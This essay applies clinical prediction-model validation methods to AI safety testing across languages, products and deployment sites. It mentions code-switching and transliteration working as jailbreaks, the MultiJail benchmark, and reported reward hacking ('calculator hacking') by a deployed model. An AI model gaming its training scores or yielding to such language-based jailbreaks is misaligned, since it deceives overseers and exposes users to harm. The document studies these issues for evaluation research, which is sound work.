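# Testing whether AI safety behavior carries over to new languages, cultures and uses, with methods from clinical prediction research

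## How clinical researchers test whether a prediction model works at a new site

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. Doctors use these models to help decide who should have a biopsy or start a preventive drug. Researchers usually build a model from the records of one or a few hospitals, and other hospitals then want to use it on their own patients. Medical statisticians have studied for decades whether models still perform well at new hospitals, and the results have often been disappointing. The same question now arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers test their safety mostly in English and then release them to speakers of many other languages.

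### What a prediction model outputs

A common type of model, logistic regression, adds up a patient's characteristics, each with its own weight, and converts the sum into a probability. A worked case in *Diagnostic Added-Value of Serum CA-125 on the IOTA Simple Rules* concerns a premenopausal woman with a mass on her ovary. Two facts about her enter the formula. One is the result of the IOTA Simple Rules, a checklist of ten ultrasound features that sorts masses into benign, malignant and inconclusive; hers is inconclusive. The other is her blood level of CA-125, a protein that is often high in ovarian cancer: 325 units per milliliter. The sum is

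L = −4.011 + 2.101 + 0.023 × (ln(325)³ − 72.7142) ≈ 0.87

The −4.011 is a constant that sets the starting level of risk, 2.101 is the weight for an inconclusive scan, and the last term grows with CA-125. The conversion to a probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) ≈ 0.704

Her estimated risk of cancer is therefore 70.4%, well above the 50% threshold at which the paper recommends referring a patient to a gynecologic oncologist. Only the two facts about her come from the hospital using the formula. The developers estimated the constant and the weights from their own patients, and any hospital that adopts the formula also adopts those numbers.

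### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers judge a model's probabilities mainly by their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients with the condition from patients without it. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, also called the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the condition.

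A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration. Take 400 imaginary patients in four groups of 100, and a model that gives every one of them exactly double the true risk:

| Group | Predicted risk | Patients who develop the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5 of 100 |
| B | 20% | 10 of 100 |
| C | 40% | 20 of 100 |
| D | 80% | 40 of 100 |

The c-statistic here is 0.74. It would also be 0.74 if every predicted risk were correct, because doubling the risks doesn't change the order of the patients. But the model predicts 150 cases and only 75 occur. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they treat groups B, C and D, and the 100 people in group B take a drug even though their actual risk is only 10%.

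*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million UK patients. The NICE Framingham formula had very slightly better discrimination than QRISK2, with a c-statistic of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

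Statisticians often express calibration as two numbers, an intercept and a slope. The calibration intercept should be 0. A negative value means the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive value means it underestimates risk. The calibration slope should be 1. A lower value means the predictions are too extreme, so high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

### Internal, temporal and geographic validation

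Testing a model on the records used to build it overstates its performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of various sizes and fitted a model to each to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. A model fitted to the whole dataset had a c-statistic of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples had c-statistics from 0.7 to just under 1 when tested on those same samples. The high scores came from overfitting to chance patterns in the sample.

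Internal validation corrects for this by testing the model on data from the population used to build it. Many researchers split their records at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other. Collins and colleagues advise against this in most cases because it leaves too few patients for either building or testing, and the two parts are not meaningfully independent. They prefer bootstrapping, in which the researcher draws a new sample of patients from the original data, with replacement, rebuilds the model on it, and records how much better the rebuilt model performs on that sample than on the original data. The researcher repeats this about 500 times and subtracts the average gap, called the optimism, from the original model's measured performance.

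Even careful internal validation does not show how well a model will work at another hospital. Researchers test this through external validation, which evaluates the finished model on data from a different place, time or population. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same place, and geographic validation uses patients from somewhere else. Both help researchers assess transportability, the degree to which performance measured in one population holds in another. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) equate internal validation with what machine-learning researchers call a test of in-distribution generalization, and external validation with a test of out-of-distribution generalization. They also warn that readers who move between the fields may be confused, because machine-learning researchers use "validation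 set" for the data on which they tune a model, while clinical researchers use "validation" for the test of its performance.

Researchers with data from many sites can get some of the benefit of an external test while they are still building a model. ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which adults with acute COVID-19 will deteriorate, was developed with data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. Its developers built the model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until they had used each region as the test. The c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

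### Three reasons for performance to vary

Statisticians have learned not to expect that much stability. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues give three reasons to expect a model's performance to differ between settings: patient populations differ, measurements differ, and both change over time.

Their main example of differing populations is *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020), which tested six diagnostic models on 4,905 patients at 17 centers in 7 countries. All the centers followed one protocol, and every ultrasound examiner had passed the same certification test or taught the course. The patients still differed greatly. At oncology centers, 26% had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at the other centers. Distance had little to do with this difference, since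 one oncology center in Milan recorded 161 malignant tumors among 367 patients, while a general center in the same city recorded one among 91.

The researchers calculated no c-statistic for one of the six, the Simple Rules checklist, which only sorts masses into classes. The other five all discriminated better at the oncology centers (c-statistics from 0.90 to 0.95) than at the general centers (0.85 to 0.93). One likely reason is that patients at the general centers resemble each other more. When most masses look harmless on a scan, the predicted risks bunch together and the few cancers are harder to pick out. Discrimination can fall in this way even if nothing is wrong with the formula, and statisticians can estimate how much of a drop comes from case mix, the make-up of the cases at a site. Calibration also varied between centers for all five models, even the three that already took the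 type of center as an input.

Measurement is a less obvious source of trouble. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78 when tested on a random split of images from the same hospitals. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the X-rays on scanner model, manufacturer and order priority. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from how those hospitals handled patients they already suspected of having a fracture. An internal test could not reveal this because the same practices affected both the training and test images.

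The data also depend on human judgment. In the ovarian tumor research, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician asked, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. The outcome can be uncertain too. When seven expert radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52, so a model's score depends on whose labels the researchers treat as the truth. Stricter measurement at the new site does not necessarily help, because the developers estimated the formula's weights from looser measurements.

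Prediction models can become less accurate as patients and measurements change over time. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, predicted an average mortality of 5.6% for British and Irish patients in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. A model can also become less accurate if doctors use its predictions to prevent deaths.

### Why calibration usually fails first

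Over those ten years, EuroSCORE's c-statistic moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, while its predicted risks went from somewhat too high to nearly three times too high. Van Calster and colleagues report the same pattern across many models, and the arithmetic of the doubling example explains a good part of it. Better surgery, or a move to a hospital that sees milder cases, lowers the risk of most patients together. This can leave the order of patients by risk almost intact while making the constant in the formula wrong for everyone.

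*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* is a recent example, involving patients who had an aortic repair. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the model's calibration intercept was 0.005, which is close to perfect. At a second hospital, the model still discriminated very well, but the intercept was 1.633. Taken at face value, this means the odds of a long stay were about five times what the model predicted, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had a real risk of around 56%. Patients at the second hospital were slightly younger but stayed longer on average, probably because of differences in care, discharge policy or referrals.

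It is tempting to think that one could guess the direction of the error from how common the condition is at the new site. A model of coronary artery disease suggests otherwise. Its developers built it on patients at 18 European and American centers, of whom 31% had the disease, and other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. On those figures alone one would expect the model to predict too little disease in Innsbruck. It predicted too much, with an intercept of −1.04. Researchers found this out only by checking predictions against outcomes on the spot. (Once they have local data they can also recalibrate, that is, adjust the predicted probabilities without rebuilding the model.)

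### Why no model is "validated"

If a model's performance depends on the patients, the measurements and the year, then one external validation only shows how well it worked in one place at one time. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling models "validated" or "externally valid". They especially criticize the rules of thumb used to justify the label, such as a c-statistic above 0.7 or 0.8 in one new dataset, for which they see no scientific basis. Collins and colleagues add that readers may take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use. Both groups say that even good performance in tens of locations would not guarantee good performance in the next one.

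That last point proves little by itself, because no finite number of tests guarantees anything. The case against the word depends on how much performance varies between sites. ISARIC 4C performed steadily across nine British regions, but another COVID-19 model, which predicts deaths in hospital, varied widely when researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average c-statistic was a respectable 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which performance at a new, comparable site should fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly double. The two models predict different outcomes and their ranges are not strictly comparable, but the British result alone would have given little warning of such wide variation between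 countries.

External validation is still useful. Collins and colleagues hold that each good result in a new setting makes success in an untested one more likely. But the evidence supports only a claim about how well the model performed on the patients studied, at those hospitals, in those years.

### How often anyone checks

The Tufts PACE registry lists 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models published between 1990 and early 2015. A citation search in March 2017 found no external validation for 807 of them (58%), and about half of the rest had only one. Among the models that had been tested, discrimination fell more when the new patients differed more from the original ones. The median fall was 3.7% for closely related populations and 17.2% for distantly related ones, on a scale where 100% means the model did no better than chance. The most heavily tested model, a version of EuroSCORE with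 94 validations, had c-statistics from 0.48 to 0.90, so a single test could have led to almost any conclusion about it.

Figures for medicine as a whole are no better, even though the field has good methods for testing models at new sites. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles on new models by 2024. In their sample of 109 such articles, 12.8% included an external validation, 80% reported discrimination, and only 28% reported calibration, the property more likely to fail. The 12.8% is lower than the Tufts figure partly because it excludes validations published later in other papers. Alpers and Westphal searched abstracts from 2025 by keyword and found that 604 of 4,354, or 13.9%, described an external validation, the highest share in 25 years. In *Implementation and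 Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) found external validation for only 27% of 56 models that hospitals and clinics had used.

### The same question for language models

Claims about the safety of language models also rest on narrow evidence. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed the open datasets that researchers use to test and improve safety and found that they are mostly in English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) notes that most multilingual tests are translations of English ones and cover few harms particular to other cultures. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies and describe most methods for making models safe, and most frameworks for testing them, as designed mainly for English and other languages with plenty of digital text.

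In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) draws a comparison with medicine, using the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, researchers found that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The original calibration data could not have revealed the problem because they included few of the people it affected.

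Clinical methods will not carry over unchanged to language models, because a language model produces text and not a probability of disease. But a clinical statistician who heard that a language model is safe, based on tests mostly in English, would know to ask which users and languages it is safe for, who judged it safe, and as of what date. They would also ask how much less safe it might be at the next site.

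## Defining the prediction, the outcome and the site for a language model

Before researchers can use clinical methods to test a language model, they have to decide what counts as its prediction. A chatbot gives an answer instead of the probability that a clinical prediction model would give. For example, it can decline to explain how to make a nerve agent without putting a number on how harmful the request was.

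Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows a particular behavior. For many prompts they found it was below 1% but above zero, so a single trial will usually miss the behavior. If the probability is 0.1% and 1,000 people each send the prompt once, the chance that at least one of them gets the harmful answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An elicitation probability describes how often the model does something. It is not a prediction the model makes, so it can't be too high or too low in the way that a predicted risk of cancer can.

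At least three approaches can get around the problem. Each uses something different as the prediction, and that choice determines which clinical measures apply.

| Translation | Prediction | What researchers compare it with | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot as a yes/no test | Refusal or no refusal | Whether the prompt is harmful | Sensitivity, specificity, d′ | None in the strict sense |
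| Guard classifier | A harm score between 0 and 1 | Whether the text is harmful | c-statistic | Intercept and slope |
| Forecasting model | The expected rate of unsafe answers at a site | The actual rate at that site | How well it ranks sites or prompts by risk | Ratio of actual to predicted rate, intercept and slope |

### The chatbot as a yes/no test

Many medical tests give only a positive or negative result, and researchers can treat a chatbot as such a test for harmful requests, with a refusal as the positive result. Sensitivity is then the share of harmful prompts that the chatbot refuses, and specificity is the share of benign prompts that it does not refuse.

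Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with 13 models, using signal detection theory, a method familiar from psychology. Imagine that every prompt looks harmful to the chatbot to some degree, that the degrees for benign and harmful prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and that the chatbot refuses whenever the degree passes a threshold. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is

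d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of harmful prompts refused, the false-alarm rate is the share of benign prompts refused, and z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64). The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the chatbot is reluctant to refuse. (This c has nothing to do with the c-statistic, but the c-statistic can be worked out from d′ on the same assumptions.) Here are invented results for one chatbot in English and in two other languages, L and M:

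| Language | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | d′ | Threshold (c) | Implied c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 | 0.99 |
| L | 75% | 1% | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| M | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 0.83 |

In language L, the chatbot distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones almost as well as in English, but its threshold for refusing is higher, so it refuses fewer prompts of both kinds. In language M, the threshold is the same as in English, but the chatbot is much worse at distinguishing the two kinds. A test with only harmful prompts would show a 75% refusal rate in both languages, so it would not reveal this difference.

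If the developer lowered the threshold until the chatbot refused 95% of harmful prompts in both languages, it would also refuse about 9% of benign prompts in L and 62% in M. Moving the threshold might therefore be enough to fix the problem in L, but M needs a model that is better at recognizing harm in that language.

User complaints would be a poor guide. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts are harmful, the chatbot fails to refuse 25 of them in each of L and M. It also refuses 99 benign prompts in L, 495 in English and 2,475 in M. People who write in M would soon complain, but people who write in L would find the chatbot more helpful than English speakers do.

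Researchers therefore have to test harmful and benign prompts together. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) does this with 450 prompts, matching innocent requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe.

Real models can also have similar scores but opposite faults. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a benchmark of when a model should call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

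Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that a chatbot's threshold can move while its discrimination stays much the same. They varied the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. The average c was 0.55 under instructions that stressed answering and 0.30 under instructions that stressed refusing, and c shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. More specific instructions, with a rule for uncertain cases, also lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). The experiment didn't vary the language, so it doesn't show whether real languages tend to resemble L or M.

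One pair of percentages isn't enough to tell whether two equal bell curves describe a chatbot well. Dong and colleagues warn that a threshold estimated from yes/no labels depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, and that researchers cannot compare it across benchmarks. A comparison of languages should therefore use the same prompts in each, though a translation may still sound more or less harmful than the original.

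Small samples also lower the highest d′ a chatbot can get. A chatbot that makes no mistakes has an infinite d′, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each count of prompts. With that correction, a perfect score gives a d′ of about 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 benign prompts, and about 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests, but tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 because of cost.

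Researchers could extend this approach by sending each prompt many times and using the share of refusals as a score, which would let them calculate a c-statistic directly, without assuming bell curves. They still couldn't check calibration, because a 30% refusal rate for a prompt is not an estimate that 30% of such prompts are harmful. Asking the chatbot for its confidence would produce a number, but this would test what the chatbot says about a request rather than how it acts on it.

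### A guard classifier's harm score

Companies often add a guard classifier to a chatbot. This is a separate model that scores prompts or responses for harm and blocks those above a threshold. It is the closest match to a clinical prediction model because it estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, and researchers can compare that estimate with people's labels. They can calculate a c-statistic, calibration intercept and calibration slope for each language, as they would for each hospital when testing a clinical model.

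A guard can rank texts well and still give poor probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with several others. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones, scoring 89.8 out of 100 on a ranking measure compared with 84.5 for LLaDA-Guard. But its F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, was lower at the standard cutoff of 50% (68.9 compared with 77.6). Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was also larger, at 13.8 percentage points compared with 8.8. The problem was already known in 2024, when *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that several earlier guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

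The expected calibration error doesn't show which way a guard is wrong. A guard could have the same error in two languages but overestimate harm in one and underestimate it in the other, so it would block too much in the first and too little in the second. The calibration intercept used in clinical prediction research would show the difference.

Calibration can also fail just because harmful prompts are rarer at one site than at another. LLaDA-Guard calculates its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. Suppose a guard like this gives a prompt a 90% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 9 to 1, and that this would be correct if the two were equally common. If only 1% of prompts at a site are unsafe, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds for this prompt are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The prompts' ranking stays the same, so the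 c-statistic would not show the error.

### Forecasting the rate of unsafe answers

An outside evaluator can also predict how often a chatbot will give unsafe answers. In this case, the chatbot corresponds to the patient and an unsafe answer to the disease.

OpenAI has tried this on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Another model then counted the misbehavior, and the researchers used the rate in these simulated conversations to forecast the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real results.

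Over three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of actual to predicted rates is a better check of calibration, because the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were ten times too low. The forecasts were generally wrong by a factor of no more than two to five. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the way training scores a model) that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall, but the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

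In clinical terms this is temporal validation, since the product is the same and the users come later. Forecasting for an untested language is harder. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) fitted a statistical model, based on item response theory from educational testing, to 1.9 million responses in 10 languages. The model predicted unsafe answers with an AUC of 0.94, and 0.875 when the researchers left out a whole language. These figures show good discrimination, but they don't show whether the predicted rate of unsafe answers for the missing language was right. A forecaster who predicts one rate per language also has only ten rates to check, whereas a hospital study may have thousands of patients.

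### Refusal, honesty and harmlessness

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the prediction, because "safe" can refer to several things, and a response can do well on one and badly on another. Refusal is whether the chatbot declines the request. Harmlessness is whether the response avoids helping someone do harm and avoids hurting the person who relies on it. Honesty, strictly speaking, is whether the chatbot says what it believes, but tests mostly check whether its claims are true and whether it admits when it doesn't know. For example, a chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine has not refused, but its answer is false and harmful. A chatbot that pretends to know nothing about a poison has refused and avoided harm, but it has been dishonest.

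A response can also be harmless because the model is incompetent. Gaikwad ran a standard set of harmful prompts in six languages on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When prompts asked for copyrighted song lyrics, the model reproduced them in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Gaikwad left these prompts out of the results because they measured ability, not safety. Researchers should count non-engagement, an irrelevant or incoherent reply that does no harm, separately from refusal. Any protection from non-engagement may disappear when the developer improves the model's command of the language.

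Treating every response that isn't a refusal as compliance is no better. Gupta and Tanwisuth did this in their yes/no analysis, which meant grouping requests for clarification, about a third of the responses, with full answers to harmful requests. They also sorted responses into six types, including clarification and safe partial help, which gives more detail. But the types are hard to apply. In a check of 105 responses, a human rater agreed with the automated label on 72.

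Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They suggest multiplying the share of prompts a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. These rates are similar, but the adjustment gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm prompt and 7 unrefused hateful prompts per 100,000 queries. The adjusted figures are closer to real exposure, but the method still counts every response other than a refusal as unsafe.

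Honesty should be measured separately, with two numbers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) calls these coverage, the share of prompts a model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A chatbot might answer 90 of 100 questions in English and get 9 wrong, and answer 40 of 100 in another language and get 4 wrong. Its selective risk is 10% in both languages, but speakers of the second get far fewer answers. A researcher who counted the unanswered questions as safe refusals would make the chatbot look better in the second language because it answers fewer questions there.

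### The model, the product and the site

Most people use a language model through a product that adds a system prompt, filters and perhaps web search. Researchers often test the model without these additions, through an API, the connection that software developers use.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and on the ChatGPT website. They put 401 questions about social bias and safety to each, with and without web search, and ran every question three times in each setting. Without search, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and with search on, the website was more accurate than the API on one benchmark. The same prompt often got a refusal in one setting and an answer in another. Some of this variation was chance,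 since in some conditions up to 21% of prompts got inconsistent answers across the three runs. Even so, a result for the API may not hold for the website.

Testing each part of a product separately doesn't show how often harmful prompts get past the whole product. Suppose a chatbot fails to refuse 25% of harmful prompts in language M and its filter misses 20%. If the two fail independently, 5% of harmful prompts get past both. If the filter misses only prompts that the chatbot also fails to refuse, 20% get through. Both parts may well fail on the same slang or unfamiliar script, so researchers have to test the whole product in that language. A developer's list of the languages that a filter, or "guard", covers can't replace this test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one guard is reported to cover 119 languages, but that multilingual guards depend heavily on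 machine-translated English data.

The deployment may matter more than the choice of model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions in six setups, which differed in the medical evidence the models received and how they retrieved it. On every safety measure, the setup accounted for more of the variation than the model family did. The questions were all multiple-choice and from one specialty, so the finding may not extend to ordinary chatbots.

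A site is a language, country or deployment context in which researchers measure performance separately. For each site, they should record which product they tested and when. If they test the bare model in English and the finished product, with its filters, in Hausa, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the language or the filters. They may still want to know how the Hausa product performs, but they should not describe the difference as an effect of language.

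### Earlier work on the same problem

The standard clinical guide by Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explains how to run an external validation study, from assembling a good dataset to evaluating a model's predictions and usefulness to doctors. No one appears to have applied that whole procedure explicitly to AI safety tests, but several groups have done parts of it. Williams and colleagues come closest in practice, because they made forecasts and checked them against real use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six models on medical questions in English and Hausa and scored the answers against written guidelines. All six were competent in English, but the paper concludes that such results do not carry over to other languages. The study is small, with 128 responses, and neither of the two Hausa speakers who scored them had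 clinical qualifications.

The closest match in statistical method is work on LLM judges, which are language models that label other models' responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a judge calibrated on one system's answers remains calibrated on another's. When it doesn't, the researchers measure the average error on a sample of trusted labels and add it to the estimate as a correction. In clinical prediction, this is called recalibrating the intercept. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) instead apply ideas about transportability to claims about the internal workings of language models.

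*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) borrows from psychological testing the idea that validity belongs to a particular claim and the evidence for it, not to a test in itself. In the paper's example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that it can solve textbook algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a 95% refusal rate on a set of English prompts is fair evidence about similar English prompts, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot is "safe", which is an abstract quality that no one can measure directly.

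Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. Clinical validation methods mainly address external validity (whether a result holds in other settings), and the forecasts also address whether a test predicts later outcomes. These methods do much less for content validity (whether the test covers the relevant cases). Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks cover only known risks with predetermined triggers. If a benchmark omits a type of fraud common in Nigeria, researchers could translate the benchmark into Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo and get the same refusal rate in all three without learning whether the model refuses to help with that fraud.

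## Choosing the languages, users and prompts to test

Clinical researchers are advised to decide whom a prediction model is for before they choose the patients to test it on, which is called targeted validation. For example, T-MACS estimates the probability of a heart attack in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. If a hospital in Manchester plans to use it, researchers should test it on patients from that hospital. If a London hospital also plans to use it, they should run a second test there, even though the formula is the same. If they instead use records from a third hospital because those are easier to get, they have to describe how its patients differ from the intended ones and argue that the result still holds.

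Studies of language models often start from existing data instead. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied on automatic translations of existing benchmarks. A study that uses a translated benchmark can show how a model handles those prompts in Swahili, but the prompts may have little to do with what Swahili speakers ask.

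### Stating whom the test is for

For a chatbot, the statement of the intended population should cover at least the language, country, users, product and period. Here is an invented example:

| Part | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Language and dialect | Bengali as people in Bangladesh write it, in Bengali or Latin script, with or without English words | A model may handle formal Bengali better than everyday messages |
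| Country | Bangladesh | Bengali speakers in India have different laws, banks and slang |
| Users | Adults in the general public | Schoolchildren and doctors would ask different questions |
| Product | The free mobile app, with its standard system prompt and filters | A result for the bare model may not hold for the app |
| Period | January to June 2027 | The model, the news and common scams all change |

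Researchers can use this statement to tell which prompts belong in the test. Questions collected in Kolkata would be in Bengali but from the wrong country, so the researchers would have to justify using them.

Some benchmarks already separate countries that share a language. *BabelSafe* (2026) has 13 language settings and counts Canadian French separately from French. It takes its risk categories and rules from 17 regional regulatory sources. This helps it cover harms that regulators have written about, but a new scam or insult may spread long before any regulator mentions it.

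### Dialects, scripts and mixed languages

People often write differently from the standard language used in benchmarks. They may type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters (romanized text) or switch between two languages in one message (code-switching). A model that is safe in standard Hindi may not be safe in romanized or code-switched Hindi. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a review of Global South languages, which found that safeguards weaken sharply on mixed-language input.

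*Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, compares ordinary translation with code-switching, transliteration (writing a language in another script) and "translationese", the stilted wording typical of translated text. Each produced a different pattern of weaknesses. For transliteration, the pattern depended on the script, while code-switching still worked as an attack in the languages with the fewest resources. So a result for one form of a language is weak evidence about another form.

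Researchers should treat each common written form of a language as a separate site, then weight the results by how often people use each form. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful prompts in Bengali script and 75% in romanized Bengali. If 60% of the harmful prompts it receives are romanized, it refuses 83% overall, and a test in Bengali script alone would overstate this rate by 12 percentage points.

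Published data rarely allow this calculation. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to merge Brazilian with European Portuguese, and Simplified with Traditional Chinese, because some papers didn't specify which one was tested.

### Real use and deliberately hard prompts

The most direct way to sample real use is to draw conversations at random from the product's logs for the population in the statement. A developer can do this once the product is released, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Outside researchers usually can't access the logs and may have to ask volunteers for their prompts. If the sample is representative, its share of unsafe answers estimates the share in real use.

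Random sampling is a slow way to find weaknesses because most people ask harmless questions. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, write or select hard prompts instead. These prompts can show that a weakness exists, but the share that succeed depends on how hard the red-teamers made them.

The share of harmful prompts that get unsafe answers is easy to confuse with how often users come across harmful content. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful prompts in ten languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the prompts in Bengali and 0.95% in English. The paper concludes that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely as speakers of high-resource languages to come across harmful content unintentionally. But the researchers chose the prompts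 because they were harmful, and users' actual exposure also depends on how common such prompts are, which Yu and colleagues' adjustment takes into account. The threefold ratio would hold only if speakers of both groups of languages sent such prompts equally often.

Readers often can't tell whether a test uses adversarial prompts. Only 30% of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed were explicitly described as containing them.

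Researchers can also combine the two approaches by testing extra prompts on sensitive topics and then correcting for the excess. Suppose 2% of real prompts concern sensitive topics. A team draws 1,000 of these at random from the logs and finds 40 unsafe answers, then draws 1,000 other prompts and finds one. The raw failure rate is 41 in 2,000, or about 2%. Weighted by how common each kind of prompt is, the rate in use is

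0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.18%

More than half of this estimate comes from the single failure among the ordinary prompts. The team would need many more ordinary prompts before it could trust the figure, even though it learned more about the chatbot's weaknesses from the sensitive ones.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

MultiJail is an example of direct translation. Deng and colleagues took 15 English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. Other native speakers checked a random selection, with a target of over 97% correct. (Even at 97%, about nine prompts in each language could be mistranslated.)

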